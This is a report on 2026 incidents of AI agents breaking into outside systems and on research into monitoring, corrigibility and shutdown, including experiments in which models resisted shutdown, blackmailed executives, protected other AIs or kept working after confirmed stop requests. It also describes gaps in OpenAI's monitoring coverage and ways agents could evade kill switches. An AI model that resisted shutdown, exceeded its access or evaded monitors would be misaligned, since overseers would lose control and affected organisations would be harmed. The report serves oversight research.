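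OpenAI had the records, its tools raised alarms, and people looked into them, so more logging would not have fixed this. But one team's observations in May did not reach the people who had to judge the alert in July, and an agent probing a network during a hacking test is easy to mistake for one doing its job.

OpenAI also had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it did not run them on these evaluations. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to improve that system's detection of this kind of behaviour, so the estimate may overstate what the monitors of early July would have caught. A day's warning would have helped only if the staff who received it had acted differently from those on call on 27 June.

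Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Its detection system, which uses language models to sort through security data, flagged the break-in by connecting several signals. The company then had AI agents analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. IT Brief Australia reports that the analysis let investigators rebuild the timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoy activity.

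Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face could explain the incident from its own records. On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later OpenAI began investigating its agents because of an alert on its own network, but at first nothing connected that alert with Hugging Face.

OpenAI's responders made the connection on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and it found the name of OpenAI's software server in its own investigation. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, and Hugging Face knew what had happened on its machines.

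### The Medicare statistics portal

Hugging Face noticed that somebody had broken in, but the operator of an Australian government website learned of its break-in only when OpenAI told it.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one government body. It then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

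OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing what the company called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It waited until 10 September to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, and did so by emailing an address for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email during a daily check of the inbox the next afternoon, 12 weeks after the break-in. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.

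In its email, OpenAI said the model had read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. That finding is only as reliable as the records it was based on. A transcript should show what the agent requested and received, and the server's logs provide an independent check. Services Australia checked its logs for any activity by the agent beyond what OpenAI had described. A briefing for the minister on 18 September also reported no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records.

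Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about OpenAI's delay in reporting the breach and said the investigation would also ask why government systems had failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. He now thinks it should have told the agency sooner, even with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* adds that Kwon agreed the breach might never have been discovered if OpenAI had not reported it by email.

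For the review behind that email, OpenAI is searching around 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data, using its own models and about 7,000 dedicated chips. Information Age puts the cost at more than $500,000 a day, so three months would cost at least $45 million. The search goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), so it cannot reveal anything that happened earlier. By early October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. Nairametrics' *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations after rogue AI agent incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI has warned the work could take months.

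The wholesaler has far fewer records to search, but she has no security team. If her agent had broken into a supplier's website in its second week, she would probably find out only if the supplier noticed and told her.

### How long discovery took

The most recent incident in the table below happened in September. The Insider's *Исследователи нашли в системе мониторинга OpenAI уязвимость* mentions that OpenAI paused the training of new models late that month after a series of incidents. The Press Trust of India traces the pause to 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI had reported this by 25 September.

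| Incident | Date of action | Date found | Who found it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 enters outside systems | January 2026 | August 2026 | Anthropic, while gathering transcripts for METR | About 7 months |
| Three other break-ins by Claude models | From April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | Anthropic, in a search of old transcripts | About 3 months or more for the earliest |
| Agents post on DseWiki | From 24 May 2026 | 2 June 2026 | A moderator of the wiki | 9 days |
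| Agent enters the Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | By 12 August 2026 | OpenAI, in a review of old runs | Up to 54 days |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | By 16 July 2026 | Hugging Face | 5 days at most |
| Agent in training contacts an outside chatbot | 20 September 2026 | By 25 September 2026 | OpenAI | 5 days at most |

People found the DseWiki posts and the Hugging Face intrusion within days because somebody was watching the affected system. Incidents that had to be found by searching old records took weeks or months to discover. Those searches might have started even later without the Hugging Face intrusion, which prompted Anthropic's review. OpenAI found the Medicare breach while looking through its runs after the same intrusion.

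There was also some confusion about who knew what, which the dates in the table do not show. The DseWiki moderator saw unwanted edits in June, but outside researchers did not identify the pattern until late August. OpenAI's agents were behind the break-in at Hugging Face, but OpenAI did not realise this until four days after Hugging Face announced it.

These delays probably understate how long incidents go undetected, because the table can include only incidents that somebody has found. In October 2026, nobody could list a June break-in that would be found in December, or one that will never be found. The incidents with the longest delays are therefore the most likely to be missing.

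The people affected may wait even longer to find out. OpenAI discovered the invented earnings figures and the uploaded lakes file on 25 May and disclosed them in mid-September. In the Medicare case, OpenAI sent its email at least four weeks after its discovery, and the portal stayed online with the vulnerability open during that time.

### An outside check of OpenAI's monitoring

Companies mostly report on their own monitoring, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much of their agents' activity it covers. METR and Redwood Research had a rare chance to estimate this at OpenAI, where each sent one researcher for a pilot exercise from 21 July to 11 August. They published a summary on 22 October.

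According to CNA, the researchers estimated that only 75 to 94 percent of the traffic from OpenAI's internal agents qualified for monitoring. The estimate covers agents running on GPT-5.5 or on models at least as capable. If a monitor recognised 90 percent of the bad acts in that traffic, it would catch a single decisive act 67.5 to 84.6 percent of the time. The 90 percent figure is an assumption, since the published estimate measures only how much traffic qualified for monitoring.

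The calculation also assumes that bad acts are spread evenly across the traffic, which may not be true. The evaluations that led to the Hugging Face break-in ran without monitors on the models' reasoning, and OpenAI had also switched off other safeguards in them and told agents to hack. An agent that knew which activity was unmonitored could confine its misconduct to that activity, and average coverage would then be a very poor guide to the chance of catching it.

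METR and Redwood also found several weaknesses that agents could in principle have used to avoid monitoring or exceed their permissions. OpenAI says it has fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not checked the fixes.

The figures describe the system on or before 21 July. OpenAI was already expanding it during the exercise, and by late August the company required monitoring of the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol in all training and evaluations that involve tools. Coverage may be higher now, but outsiders have published no newer estimate.

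The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could examine internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but they worked under escort and on OpenAI's own devices, which never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what had been removed. The wholesaler can learn from the summary that even a leading developer did not monitor all of its own agents, but she can learn nothing from it about the monitoring of hers.

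## Whether an AI would accept being switched off

Finding misconduct is of limited use to the wholesaler unless she can then stop the agent. Her switch has to reach every running copy and every job the agent has set up. If the agent knows about the switch, it may also try to keep her from using it.

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) calls an AI "shutdownable" if it shuts down when people want it to. He considers MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, shutdownable whatever its goals, because it does not know that people can switch it off and could not stop them from doing so. The wholesaler's agent reads her email and can write to her, her staff and her suppliers, so it might learn that she plans to switch it off and try to prevent it. Whether it shuts down when she wants it to may therefore also depend on its goals.

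Researchers call an AI corrigible if it lets people correct it, retrain it or switch it off. An owner who knew that her agent was corrigible could worry less about its other goals, since she could stop it once a bad one showed. But corrigibility is also one of the agent's dispositions, and she would have to find out whether the agent has it.

### Why most goals give a reason to avoid shutdown

Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that AIs with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates it with a machine that has to fetch coffee. The machine can't fetch the coffee if somebody switches it off, so a sufficiently intelligent one has a reason to disable its off switch. In the same passage, quoted in *Shutdown Safety Valves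 for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026), Russell extends the point to "more or less any definite objective".

Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, replies that people have a drive to survive because evolution gave them one, and that machines will lack it unless somebody builds it in. He may be right about the drive, but Russell's coffee-fetching machine doesn't have one either. It avoids being switched off because that, like a locked door, would stop it from getting the coffee.

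Training might also unintentionally produce a preference for staying on. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites questionnaire tests by Perez and colleagues, in which more training on human feedback made language models express a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. However, questionnaire answers are weak evidence of what a model would do.

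The argument's premises are easier to challenge. They require that the AI knows people can switch it off, can act to prevent it, and plans far enough ahead for the shutdown to matter. They also require that shutdown would make the AI's goal less likely to be achieved. If the wholesaler's agent only wants full shelves and expects its replacement to fill them equally well, it loses nothing by being replaced. If it wants to control a larger budget itself, being replaced would prevent that.

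An AI may also have several goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that staying on can help with one goal and conflict with another, such as respect for people's wishes. Predicting what the AI will do would require knowing all its goals and how it weighs them. He adds that arguments about human extinction need the stronger premise that AIs would resist shutdown even when staying on would lead to catastrophe. That premise doesn't follow from the general argument, because a catastrophe would frustrate many goals.

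The second objection matters less to the wholesaler, who wants the agent to stop long before anything catastrophic happens. The first applies fully to her case, because an agent that gives enough weight to her wishes will stop when she asks. She does not know whether hers does, so the instrumental argument gives her reason to suspect that it might resist, but she cannot predict whether it will.

### The off-switch game

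An AI that is unsure what people want may have a reason to keep its off switch working. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell showed this with a simple model in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). In the model, an AI considering an action can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The AI's payoff is the human's payoff, but the AI is unsure whether the human would benefit from the action.

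Suppose that the wholesaler's agent is considering a very large order. It thinks the order is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The wholesaler knows which is true. The expected payoffs are

- acting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- switching itself off: 0
- deferring to her: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is best because she allows the good order and stops the bad one. By the agent's own standards, her veto is useful information.

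The advantage of deferring to the human shrinks as the agent becomes more confident, and it vanishes when the agent is certain. An agent sure that the order is worth +10 expects 10 whether it acts or defers. If there is any chance that the human will stop a good order by mistake, the agent does better by bypassing her.

More generally, if the agent believes that the order is good with probability *p*, and the wholesaler makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, deferring is worth

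10*p*(1 − *e*) − 20(1 − *p*)*e*.

The last column of the table gives the error rate above which the agent would rather act alone or, in the first row, switch itself off.

| Agent's confidence that the order is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring if she never errs | Error rate above which deferring is no longer best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
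| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs the AI might have and any pattern of human error, and finds that the AI's choice depends on only five statistics.

An agent that has worked in a business for six months will probably be more confident than it was in the first week, and may have seen its owner make mistakes. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognised that an AI with another source of information about what its owner wants might disable its switch, learn what it needs and only then decide. An agent with open network access and its owner's email has many such sources.

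A bigger limitation is that the AI in the game already wants what the human wants. Suppose instead that the wholesaler's agent wants a larger budget, and that the order would bring it one whether or not the order is good for her. Acting is now worth 10 to the agent in either case, while deferring is worth only 0.6 × 10 = 6, because she would stop the order 40 percent of the time. The agent is as uncertain about her interests as before, but what it could learn from her veto no longer matters to its goal.

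This is the situation with an AI whose goals are unknown. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) makes the same criticism, that the result depends on the AI already trying to serve a human's interests, and that getting an AI to do so is a difficult unsolved problem. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), Ryan Carey argued that even an AI built to learn human values can lose its reason to obey a shutdown command if its programmers make mistakes in specifying what those values might be.

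*The Veto Variable* conjectures that AIs will usually treat their goals as settled, so doubt about those goals will not give them a reason to defer. It also gives researcher Paul Christiano's rival view that training which rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown may make corrigibility stable. Neither view is proven.

### Designing an AI that does not mind

Nate Soares and colleagues set out requirements for a corrigible AI in *Corrigibility* (2015). As Thorstad summarises them, such an AI tolerates or helps with attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes. An AI that merely obeys a stop button meets only some of these requirements.

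One proposal, utility indifference, adjusts the AI's payoff so that it does equally well whether or not somebody presses the off switch. Suppose an AI expects a payoff of 100 if it keeps running and 20 if somebody stops it. Its designers add 80 to the payoff for being stopped. Interfering with the switch now takes effort and gains nothing, so the AI leaves it alone.

For the same reason, the AI gains nothing by keeping the button working. If the button breaks and repairing it would reduce the AI's payoff by one unit, the AI will leave it broken. Thornley notes that Soares and colleagues found several ways such AIs fail to be shutdownable.

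The designers also have to know the AI's payoffs to calculate the correction. If the goal it actually acquired in training makes staying on worth 500, a reward of 80 still leaves it 400 worse off when somebody stops it. If it doesn't value the reward at all, the correction has no effect.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward, added up over time, can make an AI meet all the requirements of corrigibility across a broad class of decision problems. It instead proposes several rewards in strict order of priority. The AI would consider its task only after satisfying the higher-ranked rewards for safety, so no amount of success at the task could outweigh a command to stop. To rely on this, an owner would need evidence that the trained agent follows the ranking.

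In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong looked for ways to train an AI with rewards so that repeated interruptions don't teach it to avoid being interrupted. For example, if staff often halt an agent during large orders, it gets less reward from those orders and may start avoiding them, or avoiding the staff. Such methods could help a developer who controls the training. They don't remove every other reason to resist being switched off, and a language model's training text may have covered off switches long before anyone interrupts it. The wholesaler also can't check how the developer trained her agent.

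### Thornley's theorems

Thornley proves three theorems that explain why it is hard to make an AI both useful and shutdownable. The first is about an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get somebody to press it. Thornley assumes that the agent plans at least one step ahead, prefers higher chances of the outcomes it likes better, has no objection to tampering with the button in itself, and meets a few other conditions. Such an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers to stay on, and try to get it pressed if it prefers to be off.

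The agent would leave the button alone only if it had no preference about whether the button is pressed. The second theorem shows that a useful agent will often have one. Thornley imagines an agent that makes between zero and five discoveries in either a short life or a long one, which gives 36 pairs of one short life and one long life. Suppose the agent is indifferent between a short life with three discoveries and a long life with four. It prefers a long life with five discoveries to a long life with four, so to be consistent, it must also prefer the long life with five to the short life with three. By the same reasoning, the agent can lack a preference in at most six of the 36 pairs. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to influence the button.

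Under the third theorem, the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to influence the shutdown button. For example, an agent that would rather discover 101 facts in the next period than 50 now will also give up the 50 to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101. A purchasing agent needs patience because it has to spend money on stock today to fill the shelves next month.

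Developers could try training an agent to dislike tampering with its shutdown button. But they can penalise only the kinds of tampering they think of, and a capable agent has many ways to keep a person from pressing the button, including persuading her not to. Thornley argues that nobody can currently tell whether the agent has learned a general aversion or just a list of forbidden methods, or whether the aversion would withstand a much greater temptation than any in training. So even a successful design would give the wholesaler little assurance unless somebody could verify its success.

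Thorstad replies that the first theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat something unpleasant it has found on a walk but drops it when told to. A request to stop can change what an agent prefers, either because it suggests that a person has noticed a problem or because the agent cares about people's wishes. Thorstad says anyone who predicts catastrophe should show that future AIs would care too little about people's wishes to stop.

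That is a fair demand in a debate about whether catastrophe is likely. But an owner deciding whether to give an agent access that she can't take back needs evidence that it does care enough, not just a lack of proof that it doesn't.

Thornley proposes building agents with gaps in their preferences. Such an agent prefers one possible future to another only if it would run for the same length of time in both. The wholesaler's agent would prefer three good months to three poor ones, but would have no preference between running for three months and running for six, so it would not give anything up to get the extra three.

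Thorstad describes an early test by Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained agents to collect coins in simple grid games. The agents could lengthen a game by moving to a particular square. The training rewarded them for playing short and long games about equally often, and for collecting as many coins as they could in the time they had. The agents came close to the best possible scores on both measures.

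Thorstad objects that this makes the agents less useful. They keep choosing the short game half the time even when the long one would bring in far more coins, and designers can make the loss as large as they like by adding coins to the long game. *Corrigibility Transformation* also objects that such agents treat even a tiny chance of continuing after a shutdown command as guaranteed. Grid games are also very different from the work of a language model running a purchasing department.

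### AIs that want to be switched off

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose giving an AI the single final goal of being shut down and making that goal hard to reach. They imagine a shutdown button in a safe with a coded lock. People offer the AI access to the safe in return for useful work. As long as the AI can't break the code, it does the work. If it develops the ability to hack, it opens the safe and shuts itself down, so it has no need to use that ability against people.

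Goldstein and Robinson argue that shutdown is easier to define and reward than a goal like human flourishing. It also has a natural end, because an AI can do nothing more once it has shut down. By contrast, an AI that wants at least a thousand paperclips may go on gathering resources to make sure that it has made them.

In one of their examples, they would put the shutdown procedure on a website, so that an AI that learned to get online would find it and stop. Conitzer develops a similar idea, in which visiting a particular public web page once would end the AI. He would surround the AI with a weak barrier, put the shutdown button just outside it, and build a much stronger barrier around both. The AI's second goal would be to help people, which it would do as long as it could not reach the button.

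This tripwire would not work for the wholesaler. She gave her agent open network access on purpose, so the agent would visit the page on its first day and stop. She could tie shutdown to another ability, such as breaking into other companies' computers. But somebody would have to set up a tripwire for every dangerous ability and make sure it worked before the ability could do harm.

The proposal has other weaknesses. Soares and colleagues worried that an AI like this would manipulate people into switching it off, for example by behaving badly, although Goldstein and Robinson think this problem is not so serious. The AI might come to care more about pressing the button than about shutting down, which would give it a reason to disconnect the button and keep pressing it. Conitzer also worries that people might restart an AI that had shut itself down and make the button harder to reach. They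 might also come to depend on an AI that one day works out how to shut itself down, which would be a disaster for a business that has let its purchasing staff go.

It is also hard to know whether an AI has acquired the goal of shutting down. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that training may instil a different goal from the intended one, and that their proposal does little about the treacherous turn described earlier. If an AI gained a dangerous ability and did not shut down, people would learn that the design had failed, but the AI would already have the ability.

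### Palisade's experiments and the dispute about instructions

In 2025 Palisade Research, which also ran the self-replication experiments described earlier, tested how models respond to being switched off. In the main study, which Thorstad describes, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked 13 models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, the model received a message saying that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

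The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted being switched off in 88 to 95 percent of runs. *The Law of Stop* (2026) reports that the whole study included more than 100,000 trials and that the highest rate for any model was 97 percent.

These first rates are less surprising given that the researchers had told the models to finish the task and had not told them to accept shutdown. When they added that instruction, resistance fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to allow the shutdown even if it interrupted the task reduced its rate to 67 percent, and telling it that this took priority over every other instruction reduced the rate to 2 percent.

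Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. They ran a similar but stricter test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, counting anything except immediate compliance as a failure. The model complied in 7 percent of runs at first, and in 84 percent after a warning that it should allow a shutdown. Its written reasoning often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. It complied in all 1,000 runs when the instructions clearly gave shutdown priority and explained how to comply. It also complied every time when the message added that a newer model would replace it. Thorstad reports that the clearer instructions eliminated resistance in all three models the group tested.

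DeepMind's researchers concluded that the experiment gives little evidence of a drive to survive. Palisade agrees that the models were mostly trying to finish their task, and says it never claimed otherwise. It says clearer instructions help, but removing the ambiguity "often does not eliminate" resistance. Futurism's *Go Out Swinging* quotes this finding and Palisade's warning that AI models will often face conflicting instructions in real use.

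Both sides accept that an unfinished task can be enough to make a model resist being switched off, even without a survival instinct, as the coffee argument predicts. They disagree about how reassuring it is that better wording helps. If owners can reliably put "stop when told" above everything else, the problem is manageable in current models. But small changes in wording greatly altered the results, and an owner cannot foresee every case in which her instructions will conflict.

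DeepMind's group also asked the models to shut down after they had finished the maths, and the models always complied. The wholesaler's agent can never be asked to shut down after finishing its task, because keeping shelves full is a task with no end.

Thorstad doubts that one study of one harmless task can reveal much about dangerous situations, and notes that most of the persistent resistance came from a single model. Another experiment suggests that models don't resist shutdown only to finish a task. Anthropic placed models in a simulated company and threatened to decommission them. According to *The Law of Stop*, leading models blackmailed the executive responsible in 79 to 96 percent of runs. Anthropic found that most models still did so when they had no assigned goal and their replacement was their only conflict with the company. It could not tell how much of this came from a wish to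 survive, bad reasoning about the company's interests, or suspicion that the scene was staged.

An AI might also protect other AIs. Fortune (2026) reports on University of California research in which models acted to preserve one another. The researchers suggest that the models may be imitating human concern for others, or may be generally averse to harming other agents. If so, an owner who asks one agent to help shut down another should not assume that it will help.

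### How models of 2026 respond to a request to stop

The most extensive test of recent models is by Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*. They inserted a request to stop into records of agents at work and observed what the model did next. The records came from two sets of test tasks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions with coding agents. They ran 63,000 tests, combining 50 tasks or sessions from each source with six kinds of request, ten points of interruption and seven models.

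An agent has good reason to doubt a message telling it to stop, since anyone might have written it. Biyani and colleagues therefore gave the models a tool to check whether a request carried the trusted operator's digital signature. With this tool available, the models failed to comply in 0.8 percent of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 percent on SWE-chat.

The researchers also ran tests without signatures. In other tests, they hid fake requests in files and search results that the models read while working, and the correct response was to keep working. The table shows the results on Terminal-Bench.

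| Model | Failed to comply, signature check available | Failed to comply, no signature check | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

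Without signatures, the models that stopped most readily for their operator tended to stop for strangers too. An agent on the open internet regularly reads text from strangers, so if the wholesaler's agent obeys every message that tells it to stop, a competitor could halt her orders with an email. But if the agent ignores messages it can't verify, it may ignore hers. A signature check largely resolves this conflict for Claude Fable 5, whose failure rate fell from 23 percent to zero.

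On SWE-chat, 60.8 percent of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Kimi K3, for example, verified one request and then postponed stopping because it had finished a fix but not yet submitted it. When another request told the same model that it had nearly used up its budget and must stop, it wrote that it needed to hurry. In most of the failures on the two sets of test tasks, the model kept working without openly refusing, so an owner who watched only for refusals would have missed those failures.

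Grok 4.6 did much better in Biyani and colleagues' test than Grok 4 did in Palisade's study, but the two tests measure different things. Palisade's models could interfere with the shutdown itself. Biyani and colleagues recorded only how a model responded to a shutdown request, and they blocked any commands it tried to run. An agent that persuaded its owner never to send a request would therefore get a perfect score on their test.

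The developer sessions are the more realistic part of the study. Other AI models judged them about as realistic as transcripts of real use. Four of the seven models complied in all 3,000 of their tests in these sessions. If the tests were independent, the rule of three would put each of these models' true failure rates below 0.1 percent, but the tests reuse the same 50 sessions, so the true rates could be higher.

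Biyani and colleagues also tested only goals given to a model in its instructions. They say that an agent with a misaligned goal from its training might resist more, and they leave this for future work. The low failure rates are therefore reassuring about obedient agents with unfinished work, but they are much weaker evidence about an agent that complies in tests because it has other plans.

*The Law of Stop* points out that a model's refusal to stop is only text until the software around the model carries out its next command. An owner who controls that software can stop the agent without its cooperation. The wholesaler controls the software on her own account, but may not control it on servers the agent has rented.

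## How a connected AI is stopped and reset

An agent's action passes through several stages before it affects anyone. The model produces a command, the harness carries it out on a machine, a network delivers the request, and an outside service accepts it because the credential is valid. People can interrupt the agent at any of these stages. The wholesaler controls some of them herself, but for others she needs help from the developer, a hosting company or strangers.

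### Where people can stop an agent

The table starts with the model and works outward.

| Where people intervene | What stops | What can continue | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model output | New decisions by the agent | Programs it has already started and orders it has already placed | Whoever runs the model, usually its developer |
| Processes | The harness and other programs on that machine | Programs on other machines | The machine's owner or the hosting company |
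| Credentials | Use of the accounts they unlock | The agent itself, and its use of accounts nobody knows about | The account's owner and the service that hosts it |
| Network | Traffic to and from the isolated machines | Programs inside the isolated network, and everything outside it | The network's operator |
| Outside accounts and code | Further use of that account or new downloads of that code | Copies that other people have already installed | The operator of each site and the owner of each copy |
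| The internet itself | Much long-distance traffic | Copies running on local machines | Network companies and governments in many countries |

Refusing model output is the most powerful of these measures against a hosted agent, because it works even if nobody can find the server that runs the harness. But the wholesaler can't order the developer to refuse. Goryachev notes on a personal website that a company running agents on someone else's model can shut down only its own integration. The wholesaler can close her account with the developer, which is enough if all of the agent's requests go through that account.

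The Monday packaging job would keep running after this, because it is an ordinary program that doesn't need a model, so she has to end it separately. If she ends it while the agent is still working, the agent may notice that the packaging has run out and set up the job again, since its instructions are to keep the shelves full. Similarly, an agent with administrator rights could create new logins while her staff are cancelling the old ones. It therefore makes sense to cut off the model's output before ending the job and cancelling the logins.

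Cancelling an agent's credentials works wherever the agent is running. In May 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. Participants warned that isolating one machine may not contain an agent that can use many connected services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. NIST's report on the workshop lists credential revocation among the areas that need more attention.

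An owner can make revocation easier by giving the agent its own credentials that expire quickly. If the wholesaler had to issue her agent a new login every morning, she could end its access by doing nothing, instead of having to remember and cancel every permanent login it had.

The effect of isolating a network depends on where the model runs. If the wholesaler disconnects an office computer, the harness on it can no longer reach the developer's model, so the agent can't plan anything new. An agent that holds its own weights could keep working inside the isolated network. Isolation also doesn't stop anything the agent has already set up elsewhere. Duncan Greatwood, the head of a security company, makes the same point about human intruders in Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*. He says they often move through trusted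 connections or stolen credentials well before anyone responds, and that isolation is not enough without control inside the network.

Accounts and code on outside services are usually the slowest to deal with, because the agent's owner can only ask each service's operator to act, and that operator may have as little help as the one who runs DseWiki.

### Three hours in September

Stopping an AI takes at least as long as deciding to stop it. At the beginning of September 2026, OpenAI still relied on people to make that decision. According to The Next Web (2026), automated alerts paged researchers and security engineers, who had to pause the activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI wanted severe cases to trigger a shutdown automatically but had not yet achieved this.

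On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused training after the incident.

| Approximate time since the agent got out | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | An alert goes out |
| 18 minutes | Staff acknowledge the alert |
| 2 hours 50 minutes | Staff stop the run by hand |

The run was not stopped automatically. Detection was quick, and someone acknowledged the alert almost at once. About nine-tenths of the delay came between that acknowledgement and the stop. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, staff should have dismissed it or paused the run about two hours earlier.

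MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports a warning from participants in NIST's workshop that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react. A person who takes two hours to be sure before stopping an agent gives it two more hours to act, though there are good reasons to hesitate. Interrupting a training run is expensive, and most alerts in a system that watches millions of actions will be false.

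### OpenAI's Control Room

On 9 November 2026 OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for cutting off model output to its research jobs. A job might be a training experiment, an evaluation or a large batch of data processing. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) goes through the process, quoting OpenAI:

1. A researcher starts a job. The job's code registers with Control Room, which links it to an approved safety case (a documented argument that the work is safe to run) and gives it an identifier.
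2. The code attaches this identifier to every request it makes for model output.
3. Before answering a request, the inference engine, which runs the model on specialised chips, asks Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If Control Room gives permission, the engine returns the model's output.
5. To stop the job, a person or a monitoring system instructs Control Room to mark its identifier as stopped.
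6. When the engine next asks, Control Room denies permission and the engine refuses the request.

The job's code can keep running after this, but it gets nothing more from the model. OpenAI therefore doesn't have to rely on each researcher's program to shut itself down properly, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* explains. This matters when many researchers write their own code, and even more if an agent has altered that code.

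Engines also refuse output by default, so if Control Room fails, they stop producing output instead of continuing without permission. An agent that disabled Control Room would cut itself off along with everyone else. The drawback is that an ordinary fault in Control Room could halt research across OpenAI.

OpenAI says that within 35 seconds of Control Room receiving an instruction, the job can no longer make progress. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* quotes the company blaming the delay on a caching layer. A cache briefly stores recent answers so the engine doesn't have to ask again for every request. A permission granted just before the stop can therefore remain usable until it expires. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

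If an agent took one action every five seconds, it could take seven actions in 35 seconds. At the same rate, 1,200 agents, about the number involved in the July message board, could take 8,400.

The amount of data an agent could send gives another sense of scale. The table assumes a connection that carries 1 gigabit per second.

| Time before the stop takes effect | Data the agent could send |
|---|---|
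| 35 seconds | 4.4 gigabytes |
| 15 minutes 35 seconds | 117 gigabytes |
| 2.5 hours | 1.1 terabytes |

The last row corresponds to the delay between acknowledgement and stop in September, and 1.1 terabytes is about the size of the largest open models' weights. The channel the agent found in September was far narrower, so far less data could have left. The middle row assumes that an alert takes 15 minutes, as it did in September, and triggers Control Room automatically. That would still leave time to send a file about as large as the 122-billion-parameter model in Palisade's replication experiments. A fast switch works best together with a limit on outgoing data.

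As CIOL points out, the 35 seconds begin only when the instruction arrives. If staff had used Control Room in September and taken just as long to decide, the agent would have run for almost exactly as long. The improvement depends on letting monitoring systems give the instruction themselves, and OpenAI has connected its misalignment monitors to Control Room so that they can.

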